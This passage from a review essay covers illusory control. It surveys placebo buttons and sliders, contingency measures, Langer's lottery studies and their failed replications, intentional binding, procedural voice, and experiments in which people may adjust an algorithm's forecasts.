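# Illusory control: how interfaces that seem to let users modify an automated system can increase trust in it

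## What illusory control is and how trust is measured

Illusory control is a user's belief that they influence a system's output more than they do. One example is a slider labeled "Popularity" beside a Twitter feed. In the working version, each of the slider's seven positions shows posts within a certain range of likes. In an identical-looking version, the software randomly divides the posts into seven equal groups and shows one group per position. The feed changes in both versions when the user moves the slider, so the user would have to compare the posts' like counts to tell which version is running. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested such a slider in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) and found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues partly replicated the design in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings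 in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) and found a much smaller effect.

The shuffling slider is a placebo control, meaning a button, slider or setting that doesn't do what its label says because it does nothing or acts at random. Illusory control can also arise with settings that do work, and with automation ranging from thermostats to autopilots to AI models that give advice. Ben Shneiderman's 1985 rules of interface design include supporting an "internal locus of control", the user's sense that events follow from their own actions. That sense becomes a problem when it raises trust in a system without improving the system.

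*How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction and found that they used "agency" and "autonomy" for the experience of causing an outcome, for material influence over a situation, and for the feeling that an outcome fits one's values. Few of the papers defined either word. Two narrower terms are less ambiguous. Perceived control is how far a person believes they can influence an outcome, whether or not they can. Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an event by one's own action.

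### Actual control as contingency

To show that someone overestimates their control, a researcher needs a figure for the control they have. Psychologists use contingency, written ΔP: the probability of an outcome when a person acts, minus its probability when they do not. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* gives the usual formula:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

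Here, a is the number of times the person acted and the outcome occurred, and b is the number of times the person acted and it did not. The corresponding counts for when the person did not act are c and d. A ΔP of 1 means full control, 0 means no control, and a negative value means the action makes the outcome less likely.

Illusory control is the amount by which a person overestimates how much an outcome depends on their actions. Suppose someone opens a feed 40 times, hoping to see a widely liked post on the first screen, and the feed's slider only shuffles the posts.

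| | Liked post appears | No liked post |
|---|---|---|
| User moves the slider | 15 | 5 |
| User leaves it alone | 15 | 5 |

Actual control is 15/20 − 15/20 = 0. If the user rates their control at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and we read that as 0.40 (a common-sense convention), their illusory control is 0.40. If the slider had a slight real effect, so that a liked post appeared on 16 of the 20 occasions when the user moved it, actual control would rise to 0.05 and the same rating would overstate it by 0.35. The zero-control case is close to a standard laboratory condition in which the outcome occurs 75% of the time with or without the action. People in that condition tend to report at least moderate control, according to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*.

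How much control a user has depends on which outcome goes into the formula. Moving the shuffling slider reliably changes the posts on the screen, so the user has nearly full control over whether the posts change, and their sense of agency over that outcome is accurate. They have no control over whether the posts become more popular.

A user who moves the slider on every visit leaves the bottom row of their table empty. They have seen 15 successes in 20 attempts, but they can't compare this with what happens when they leave the slider alone. Similarly, pedestrians who always press the crossing button always see the light change eventually, but they can't tell from this whether it would have changed anyway.

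Short runs of experience can also mislead an attentive person. Even if a control is programmed to have no effect, the outcome may, by chance, occur slightly more often after someone uses it than when they don't. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports an experiment in which people often claimed influence they lacked, but their claims followed these chance correlations. This suggests that an illusion of control can come from reasonable learning from a small sample, without an inflated view of oneself.

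All of this requires knowing the true contingency. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets it. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that researchers almost never know it outside the laboratory. This makes everyday examples of illusory control hard to prove.

### Four ways of having less control than it seems

Placebo controls are the best known, and the usual example is the disconnected office thermostat. The evidence for it is thin. *Placebo Stats*, in ACHR News, a trade paper for heating and cooling contractors, reports an informal web survey in which 51 of 70 respondents said they had installed dummy thermostats. That is enough to establish that the practice exists, but the respondents selected themselves, and the survey doesn't show what share of offices have one. The far larger claim that 90% of office thermostats are dummies comes from one specialist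 in a Wall Street Journal story, which John R. Hall relayed on a heating-trade forum.

Crossing buttons are better documented because public agencies run them. Press coverage of New York's buttons goes back at least to *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button* (Luo, 2004). A spokesperson for the city's transportation department later told CNN that only about 100 of 1,000 crosswalk buttons work, as quoted in Ingram's *We are all surrounded by "placebo buttons"*. In Chicago, WBEZ's *Mixed Signals* (2016) reported that about 400 of the city's roughly 3,000 signalled intersections had active buttons, and a deputy transportation commissioner said the city did not know how many dead ones remained.

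CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* cites the head of the US elevator industry association, who said that manufacturers phased out working door-close buttons for riders after the 1990 disability law. But the New York Times article behind that story, as archived by the change tracker News Sniffer, gives no count of the working buttons that remain. The association's head inferred from elevators' 25-year lifespan that most are gone. In Canada, by contrast, Global News' *Reality check* found that most crossing and door-close buttons do work.

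These reports describe how the buttons are wired, but not what the people pressing them believe. Control is illusory only if people mistakenly believe they have it. Some people make the opposite mistake. WHYY's *Streetsplainer* describes Pennsylvanians who assume their crossing buttons are fake, though traffic engineers in Bethlehem and Philadelphia say the buttons work, or at least should.

A weak control works, but only slightly. Some office thermostats feed a central controller that allows each room a small deviation. With the building set to 22°C, an occupant may turn the dial down to 16 and get 21. This is ordinary engineering, but it is unclear how many occupants overestimate the dial's effect, and a survey question about "dummy" thermostats does not distinguish a weak dial from one that does nothing. Weak controls are much better documented in experiments on adjustable algorithms,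 whose output users may change, freely or within a limit. In these experiments, researchers set the limit themselves, usually to test whether limited control reduces algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm known to make errors even when it errs less than people do.

Other controls work properly but do something different from what the user supposes. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *One Push of the Button Will Do* (2010) explains that at most of its crossings a single press requests a walk signal, which comes at the next available opportunity. A pedestrian who keeps pressing to speed up the signal may feel better, but the extra presses do nothing. Privacy settings are a more consequential example. Facebook's "Friends Only" option limited which people saw a user's data, but the company kept sharing the data with third-party apps that those friends used. Privacy settings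 are also the only everyday case with direct evidence that users hold such mistaken beliefs. In earlier research that Hsu and colleagues cite, some Facebook users thought that opting out of personalised ads also stopped online tracking.

Finally, a person may have real power to intervene but be unable to use it well. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment, describes the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The review also cites pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Official investigators examined the grounding, so the crew's failure to intervene is not in doubt, but it is harder to establish what they believed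 about their own ability to catch a fault. In terms of contingency, a supervisor's control is the probability that an error gets corrected when they are watching minus the probability that it gets corrected when they are not. That difference can be close to zero even if the supervisor has a working override button.

### Satisfaction, felt control, trust and reliance

Studies of adjustable systems report several different outcomes, and the differences decide what a result means.

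| Outcome | What it is | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Liking the result | Ratings of statements such as "I enjoyed browsing the feed" |
| Felt control | Perceived control over the result, or a sense of having caused it | Ratings of statements such as "I felt in control" |
| Stated trust | Believing that the system will perform well | Questionnaires about the system |
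| Choosing to use | Taking up the system at all | Whether a person switches it on, or picks it over their own judgment |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output | Whether decisions follow the system's advice |

Hsu and colleagues measured satisfaction and felt control by asking participants how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with two statements about each. Answers to the two satisfaction statements correlated at 0.66. The felt-control statements were "I felt in control" and "The feed was the result of forces ...", and answers to them correlated at only 0.36. That is low for two items meant to measure the same thing, though perhaps not surprising, because a person can feel in control of a slider and still know that strangers wrote the posts. The experiment did not measure trust, so we cannot tell from it whether the slider changed trust.

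Trust also differs from reliance, which is behaviour. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place intention between trust and reliance, along with the factors that can stop a person from acting on an intention. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. An employee may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Adopting a system also differs from relying on it, because a person can choose to use it and then overrule half its outputs. A study therefore can't establish higher trust in an adjustable system by measuring satisfaction alone, or greater reliance by measuring trust alone.

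### When trust is warranted

Whether more trust is good depends on the system. Trust is warranted when it matches how well the system performs on the task, a match Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads people to use automation where they should not. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, and it leads people to reject automation that would help, as operators did with automated controllers in some paper mills.

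Lee and See add two properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a system's accuracy varies from 60% to 95% and a user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor, even if trust is about right on average. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular function and moment rather than applying to the whole system. If a user finds that one setting works well and concludes that the whole system is reliable, their trust has low specificity.

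Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust is warranted only if it is caused by the system's real ability to do the job. For example, a polished interface often accompanies an accurate model, because well-funded projects can afford both. But if users trust the system because of the polish, making the model worse would leave their trust unchanged. They propose testing this by measuring trust, changing the true quality of the model (by handicapping it, say, or replacing it with one that is always right), then measuring trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

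This causal test and calibration can give different results for a placebo control. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, but its users expect 60%. If adding a slider that does nothing raises their expectation to 70%, their calibration has improved. But the slider caused the increase, and it won't prompt them to revise that part of their estimate if a later update cuts accuracy to 50%. Controls that work are harder to judge, because if a user's adjustments improve the output, higher trust in the adjusted result may be correct.

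Jacovi and colleagues also require perceived risk, meaning that the user must think the system could fail and that the failure would matter to them. Without this risk, they argue, there is no trust to measure, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing of interest. This standard is hard to meet in research that often uses short online tasks with little at stake.

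Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, following its advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They argue that trust ratings are not enough to show this, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Eight of the studies reported how often users agreed with the AI, which has a similar weakness. In 20 of the 22, participants answered before and after seeing the advice, so that researchers could see how it changed their answers.

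To see why the first answer matters, suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| First answer | AI advice | Questions | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches to the AI's answer on 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps their own answer on 4 |
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer |

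The person ends up agreeing with the AI on 90 questions, and their accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. They overrely on the AI by accepting 16 of its 20 wrong answers, but they had already made the same mistake alone on ten of those questions. Two measures that Raees and Papangelis found in about half the studies exclude these shared mistakes. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's own errors that they correct when the AI is right, here 24 of 30, or 0.8. Relative self-reliance is the share of their own correct answers that they keep when the AI is wrong, here 4 of 10, or 0.4. If adding a slider to this AI raised agreement from 90 questions to 93, we could not tell from agreement alone whether the person had corrected three more mistakes or abandoned three more right answers.

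## Psychology experiments on the feeling of control

Research on illusory control began with gambling. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer published six studies of games of chance in which people behaved as though skill could help them win. She defined an illusion of control as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Because this is a belief about outcomes, it resembles a user's trust in a system more than the feeling of being in charge. Much of the later dispute over her work is about whether her experiments measured this belief at all.

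### Langer's lottery

In the best-known study, Langer sold 53 office workers $1 tickets for a lottery with a $53 prize. The tickets were cards showing football players. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and the other 26 each received a card matching one that a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked each worker to name a price for selling the ticket back. Choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, according to *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021), a review of the research that followed. *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1996) reports that ten choosers and five non-choosers at first refused to sell.

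A selling price is only indirect evidence of what the seller believes. Each ticket had a 1 in 53 chance of winning $53, so it was worth $1 on average. If the $8.67 asking price reflected only belief in winning, a typical chooser would have put their chance at about 16%, rather than the true 1.9%. It seems more likely that something else raised the price. Choosers may have liked the player on their card, or expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won.

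Bar-Hillel and Neter tested whether people keep a lottery ticket only when they overrate its chance of winning. They gave 61 engineering students numbered tickets, without letting them choose, and offered each student an expensive chocolate truffle for swapping tickets with a classmate. Thirty-six refused, but only five of them thought their own ticket was more likely to win. When the researchers offered to swap pens instead, over 90% of students agreed. Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that students feared regretting the ticket swap. Their evidence for regret is weaker than their evidence against overrated odds, because refusals did not fall consistently when they ensured that students would never learn whether a ticket they gave up had won.

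The results of another of Langer's studies are harder to explain in other ways, because it also measured how confident people were. Participants did not choose their tickets. Some learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered everyone the chance to swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning. Langer concluded that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features typical of games of skill, namely choice, active involvement, competition and familiarity.

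She and Jane Roth added early success to the list. Participants guessed the results of 30 coin tosses, and each received rigged feedback that they had been right half the time. Those whose correct guesses came early thought they were better at guessing. This finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's replication database entry, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists a successful online replication from 2022 with a smaller effect than expected, and a second replication with mixed results.

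The ticket study has replicated less well. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues ran four experiments in 1995 to reproduce it, and all four failed. In a passage quoted in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, they suggested that there might be "a sea of unreported failures to replicate" behind the published successes, but also that the effect might exist and be highly volatile. Other evidence is mixed. Wohl and Enzle's *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) found that people with a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. Filippin and Crosetto's *Click'n'Roll* (2016) measured how much risk people took with real money and found no difference between those who resolved the gamble themselves and those who could not.

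### Judging control over a light

In four experiments published in 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson measured perceived control by asking students directly how much control they had, rather than inferring it from prices. The students repeatedly decided whether to press a button, and a green light then either came on or did not. Because the experimenters set how much pressing the button affected the light, they could compare each student's estimate with the actual degree of control.

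Students who were not depressed overestimated their control over the light when it came on often or when they wanted it to, even though pressing the button made no difference. They underestimated their control when they did have some but the outcome was unwelcome. Depressed students were surprisingly accurate throughout, a finding that became known as depressive realism.

The finding that people overestimate their control has held up better than the difference between depressed and nondepressed people. A 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco, described in *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, found that both groups overestimated their control, by 0.53 standard deviations among depressed participants and 0.60 among the rest. *Sadder ≠ Wiser: Depressive Realism Is Not Robust to Replication*, a 2022 paper by Dev and colleagues covered by Tech Explorist, repeated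 one of the 1979 experiments. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four experiments, which had the least robust results. This dispute matters less for interfaces than the finding that a frequent, welcome outcome can make a useless button seem effective. A placebo slider would have much the same advantage in a recommendation feed that people already enjoy on most visits.

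Thompson, Armstrong and Thomas (1998) proposed that people judge their control with a mental shortcut, the control heuristic. On this account, people ask themselves whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and what they did, rather than calculating how much the outcome depends on their actions. If both answers are yes, they feel in control. The shortcut usually works, because people who control something tend to intend the result and see it follow from their action, but it fails when the intended result follows the action by chance.

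This explains why students took credit for a light they wanted but not for one they did not want. They did not intend to produce the unwanted light, so one of the two conditions was missing. Thompson's later summary, *Illusions of Control* (1999), lists other circumstances that encourage the error, including personal involvement, knowing in advance which outcome one wants, and focusing on successes.

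A slider that shuffles a feed meets both conditions, because the user wants different posts and sees them a moment after moving it. The heuristic lets people judge their control without comparing like counts, which would show that the slider only shuffles the posts. It also implies that a working control could feel useless if its effect is slow or hidden.

### When people underestimate their control

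People who have no control over an outcome can only misjudge their control by overestimating it, so even random errors will average out to an overestimate. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) argued that psychologists had mistaken this artefact for a general human tendency to overestimate control, because they had mostly studied situations in which people had little or no control.

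*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. The click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Participants overestimated their control at 0% and 15% and underestimated it at 85%. The researchers concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, overestimating it when it is low and underestimating it when it is high.

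If everyone's estimate landed a third of the way from the truth toward 50%, someone with no control would report 17%, someone with 85% control would report 73%, and someone with full control would report 83%. But participants with full control were accurate, perhaps because a button that never fails is easy to recognise.

Harvard University revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of this paper's authors, in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, part of a project in which her collaborators checked where their data came from, records that she handled all the data files for this paper. Her co-author Don Moore never had access to the raw data, but he has since reported that a direct, preregistered replication of the second of the three studies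 largely reproduced the original results. That study therefore has support that doesn't depend on Gino's files, while the other two need more caution.

If the pattern is right, a designer can't assume that users will be overconfident about every control. Users may overestimate the effect of a placebo slider but underestimate the effect of one that works well, though imperfectly. That underestimation could lead them to trust the system less than its performance justifies.

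### Does choice create the illusion?

Klusowski, Small and Simmons made the most thorough challenge to Langer's ticket result in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021). They expected the effect to be robust, and ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, publishing their plans before collecting the data. In a typical experiment, some participants chose a lottery number and others received one at random, and every number had the same chance of winning.

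The first nine experiments found no effect. The researchers varied the measure, asking how likely people felt they were to win, how confident they were, or how much of a 50-cent bonus they would bet. They had people choose before or after the computer drew the winning number. They showed a roulette wheel, and made the odds hard to calculate or left them unknown. They also tried identical-looking chocolates, in case choosing had more effect in matters of taste. In a laboratory session, people who picked their own chocolate enjoyed it about as much as people who received one (7.11 versus 7.00 on a nine-point scale). In another group, 69% left the choice to chance when they could have made it themselves.

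A finding of no effect can mean that the measure is too crude to detect one. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which choosing actually helped some participants. In the lottery version, those participants could pick from numbers with chances of winning between 10% and 60%. In the chocolate version, labels showed them the flavours. The same measures detected a difference this time.

| What participants chose | Measure | With choice | Without choice |
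|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery numbers with equal odds | Amount bet, out of $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Lottery numbers with different odds | Amount bet, out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Unlabelled chocolates | Expected satisfaction, 1 to 9 | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Labelled chocolates | Expected satisfaction, 1 to 9 | 7.84 | 6.04 |

The small difference for unlabelled chocolates could have been due to chance. So people raised their expectations only when choosing could get them something better.

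Four more experiments seemed to show the illusion. Participants saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which held a $1 bonus, and estimated the chance that theirs was the winner. In the first of the three-box experiments, participants who chose their box estimated 35.6% on average, and those who didn't estimated 32.1%. Those who chose also gave higher estimates in the other three experiments. But between 76% and 85% of participants gave the correct odds, so the whole difference came from a minority.

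Klusowski and colleagues argue that this minority already believed some boxes were luckier than others, and that choice merely let them take the box they favoured. Suppose there are 100 people and three boxes. Eighty people think the boxes are equal, while twenty think the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If everyone chooses, those twenty all take the middle box, and people's average estimate for their own box is about 36.7%. If a computer hands out the boxes, only a third of the twenty get the middle one, and the average is 33.3%. Choosing therefore appears to raise the average by more than three percentage points, even though nobody's beliefs about the boxes have changed.

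To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at the box each person rated most highly, whether or not it was theirs. Its rating should rise after people choose if choosing makes a box seem luckier, but stay the same if choosing only reveals an existing favourite. In the final two experiments, some participants gave their estimates before anyone had a box, some after choosing one, and some after receiving one at random.

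| Average rating of the top box | Before selection | After choosing | After random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 16 | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Experiment 17 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

The top rating was no higher after choosing in either experiment, and in one comparison it was significantly lower. Between a quarter and a third of participants gave unequal odds before choosing, despite instructions that every box had the same chance.

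In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people on a different recruitment platform. They got unequal estimates from 22.0% of choosers, 22.2% of people with a randomly assigned box, and 20.7% of people who answered before any selection. When they compared choosers with the randomly assigned group, the data favoured no effect over an effect by 50 to 1. Superstition, such as agreeing that "your birthday affects your destiny", did predict unequal estimates. In an exploratory analysis, more superstitious people also rated their own box more highly, and the evidence for this was strongest among those who had picked it, as we would expect if they had picked a box they already thought lucky.

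Klusowski and colleagues could not say why the effect appeared when people estimated probabilities but not with the earlier measures, or where the favourites came from. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they think Langer's idea survives. Lottery players choose family birthdays because they already consider those numbers special, and Clark and Wohl see choice as one of several things that can amplify such a belief. They add that trivial guessing tasks, given to people who may not gamble, are a poor test of this. Wohl co-wrote the 2002 luck study, so he is defending a line of work he contributed to, but the objection is reasonable. However, if the belief comes first, as they suggest, giving people a meaningless choice is unlikely to create it.

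### Which claims about interfaces are in trouble

The claim most in doubt is that a menu of equivalent options makes people expect better results. If an app let users pick one of three AI assistants that were all the same model, the box experiments suggest that picking one would not raise the average user's expectation of a good answer. Some users would already believe that one name or icon was better, and they would pick it.

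The same reasoning undermines a common kind of product evidence, the finding that people who customised a system trust it more than people who did not. The customising may have had no effect, because people who already liked the system may have been more willing to explore its settings. Researchers need to choose at random who gets control. Even random assignment isn't enough if people rate only the option they ended up with, because it did not prevent the problem in the box experiments.

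People given useful information and a real choice justifiably had higher expectations. For the same reason, an adjustable algorithm could deserve more trust if its settings have real effects and let users correct its mistakes.

The challenge also doesn't apply to controls that people use repeatedly while watching the results. Participants in the lotteries made one choice and gave their estimate before seeing any result, so they had no run of successes to mistake for control. Alloy and Abramson's students had dozens of chances to see a light come on after they pressed a button, and a person browsing a feed is in a similar position. Klusowski and colleagues say that they tested only choice, and that involvement, familiarity or competition might still cause an illusion of control.

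People may also believe that a control works because someone has told them so. In an experiment that Clark and Wohl describe, patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Some were told that they could reduce the gas with a dial. The dial did nothing, but these patients reported less anxiety and fewer panic symptoms. The experiment measured distress and did not test whether patients would have trusted the equipment to keep them safe. Still, it clearly shows that a placebo control can have a real psychological effect. That effect depended on a false description, which many interface labels could also supply.

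Some slot machines have a "stop" button that halts the spinning reels, although the machine has already determined the result by then. Clark and Wohl write that many gamblers can describe a compelling sense of having caused a win by pressing it. They offer this as an observation and cite no measured effect, but it suggests that people can feel they caused an outcome without having expected better odds beforehand, a possibility the lottery experiments did not test.

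### Sense of agency under machine assistance

Researchers have often treated ratings and behaviour as interchangeable signs of illusory control. *Let me take the wheel*, a card-guessing experiment with 78 participants, examined how the two relate to each other and to the sense of agency. When asked "did you cause that?", people may answer based on what they know about the machine, or take credit because things went well, so psychologists looked for a measure that does not mention control.

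Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) tested how voluntary action affects people's sense of time. Participants watched a fast clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone, and the researchers compared these reports with trials in which the press or the tone occurred alone. When the two occurred together, the press seemed about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap between them seemed about 61 milliseconds shorter. When the researchers instead made the finger twitch by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse, the gap seemed longer.

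This shrinking of the perceived time between an action and its effect is called intentional binding. Researchers treat more binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In a simpler version of the method, people estimate how many milliseconds passed between their action and its effect, and a shorter estimate for the same real interval counts as more binding.

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I Did That! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in Their Own Actions*, used intentional binding, a measure of the feeling of control, to study computer assistance. Participants moved a mouse pointer to a target while software gave them varying amounts of help. Binding stayed intact up to a certain level of help and fell detectably beyond it, although participants were still moving the mouse and clicking. So software can take over part of an action without the user losing the feeling of having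 done it, which is useful to designers but also a possible source of illusory control.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) found a more gradual decline in the sense of agency. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and dealt with obstacles on its route while the automation did more or less of the work. The more it did, the longer the interval between action and outcome seemed to them, which indicates a weaker sense of agency. Here people correctly noticed that they were contributing less. Supervisors who are supposed to catch an autopilot's errors may be less ready to step in if they no longer feel responsible for what happens, though the experiment did not test this.

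Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found that the interval between a button press and its outcome also seems shorter when people watch a machine press the button, provided they believe that the press causes the outcome. Some of the effect therefore reflects a perceived causal link, whether the cause is a person or a machine, which makes time estimates a weaker test of personal agency. They can still be informative when an experiment keeps the causal link constant and changes only how much the person contributes.

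Binding also concerns the connection between an action and the next event, and doesn't indicate whether that event is good. The shuffling slider would presumably produce plenty of binding without improving the feed. Neither the pointing task nor the flight task measured trust, so they can't show how often people who feel they caused a change come to trust the system more.

### Being heard without having influence

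People can also influence a system by telling someone what they want. Researchers who study procedural justice, which concerns whether people find decision-making fair, call this "voice". Their experiments separate the value of expressing a view from the value of getting one's way.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave undergraduates a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set a performance goal. Others could give it only after the experimenter had announced the goal, when their opinion could no longer change it. A third group had no say. Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than the third group did.

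The researchers also measured perceived control, which accounted for only part of the rise in fairness ratings. Students therefore seem to have valued being heard for reasons beyond any influence they thought they had. One plausible reason is that being asked signals respect. If so, a feedback box could make a system seem fairer without creating an illusion of control, because users may know that their comments will change nothing.

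Having a say in a decision does not always help, and it can backfire. In 1979, Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues described a "frustration effect" in which people who received a poor outcome and learned that a peer also considered it unfair were more dissatisfied if they had voiced an opinion than if they had not. In *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008), Ulbig studied trust in government and found that having a voice without perceived influence could be as damaging as having no voice.

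These findings are compatible if expectations matter. The students who spoke after the decision knew that it was final, so nobody had led them to expect a change. Someone who expects their opinion to count and then sees it disregarded has reason to think less of the decision-maker. A placebo control that invites a specific request risks the same reaction, as does an AI system that asks for corrections and ignores them. Users will notice when a specific error they asked the system to fix comes back, although they can easily miss that a popularity slider does nothing.

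## Forecasting experiments with adjustable algorithms

In the lottery experiments, choosing a ticket or a box did not change the odds. Forecasting researchers have mostly studied control that is real but small, where people can change an algorithm's predictions, often only slightly, before using them. This research began because many people and organisations don't use statistical models, even though the models usually predict better than people do.

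### Losing confidence in an algorithm that errs

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on when people reject a better algorithm. In the first, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Each participant chose whether to base their bonus on their own predictions for ten students or on a statistical model's, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make 15 practice predictions and saw its error on each. Others made the practice predictions themselves, did both, or did neither.

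People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had practised alongside it, 83% of whom, across the five experiments, saw the model do better than the human. In two of the experiments, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance algorithm aversion.

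They attribute this to a difference in how people react to a model's mistakes and to their own. As a measure of stated trust, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched it forecast. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people with no practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own errors, a difference that could have been due to chance.

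In the larger of the two airline experiments, watching the model forecast lowered participants' trust in it but made their beliefs about its accuracy more realistic. Participants without practice expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected about 15. It actually managed about six. Watching also made participants less likely to choose the model, even though it was the better forecaster. People can overestimate an algorithm and still rely on it too little, because their choice doesn't depend only on how accurate they think it is. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

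Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, describe the evidence for algorithm aversion as mixed. Refusing to use an algorithm is also not always a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that researchers also use the term when nobody knows whether the algorithm is better, and in those cases a preference for human judgment may be sensible. In the adjustable-algorithm experiments, however, the researchers knew that the model was better, so they could count a refusal as a mistake.

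### Letting people change the forecasts

If people reject algorithms because errors are inevitable, they might accept one whose errors they could reduce. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this idea in three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (published online in 2016 and in a journal in 2018). Participants predicted the percentiles of real high school students on a standardised maths test, where the 70th percentile means scoring higher than 70% of students. Participants and a statistical model used the same nine pieces of information about each student. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so participants in the first two studies knew it was imperfect without having watched it fail.

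Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, where 288 participants each made forecasts for 20 students. They earned $5 if their average error was five percentiles or less, and $1 less for every further five percentiles, with nothing for an average error above 25. A forecaster as accurate as the model would earn $2. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four arrangements.

| What the participant could do with the model | Chose the model over their own forecasts |
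|---|---|
| Use all its forecasts unchanged | 32% |
| Change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Replace any 10 of its 20 forecasts | 73% |
| See every forecast and change it freely | No choice offered |

The percentages measure how many participants chose to use the model, and a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean more trust. The 76% accepted a model they could adjust, while the 32% accepted a fixed one. Someone who thinks that the model is mediocre and that their own judgment adds something has good reason to reject a fixed model and accept an adjustable one. Participants also rated their confidence in the model and estimated its average error, and Dietvorst and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no interesting differences between the groups on these measures in Study 1 or Study 2. So the option to adjust more than doubled use of the model without notably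 changing what people said about its quality.

Reliance, measured by how closely forecasts followed the model's, also rose. Participants who could change the model's forecasts freely ended up 8.18 percentiles from them on average, compared with 18.66 in the fixed-model group, where everyone wrote down their own forecasts without seeing the model's. This suggests that merely seeing a forecast first pulls people towards it. Limits seem to have kept people closer still, as those who chose the model with a 10-percentile limit moved its forecasts by 4.71 percentiles on average. This comparison is less certain because people who chose the model may have been already more willing to follow it. People with the fixed model also made larger errors and earned less, because more of them were forecasting alone.

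### How little control was enough

Study 2 tested whether people would still accept the model if they could barely change it. The researchers recruited 816 people online for the same task, with a maximum bonus of 50 cents. Some could use the model only as it was, while others could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

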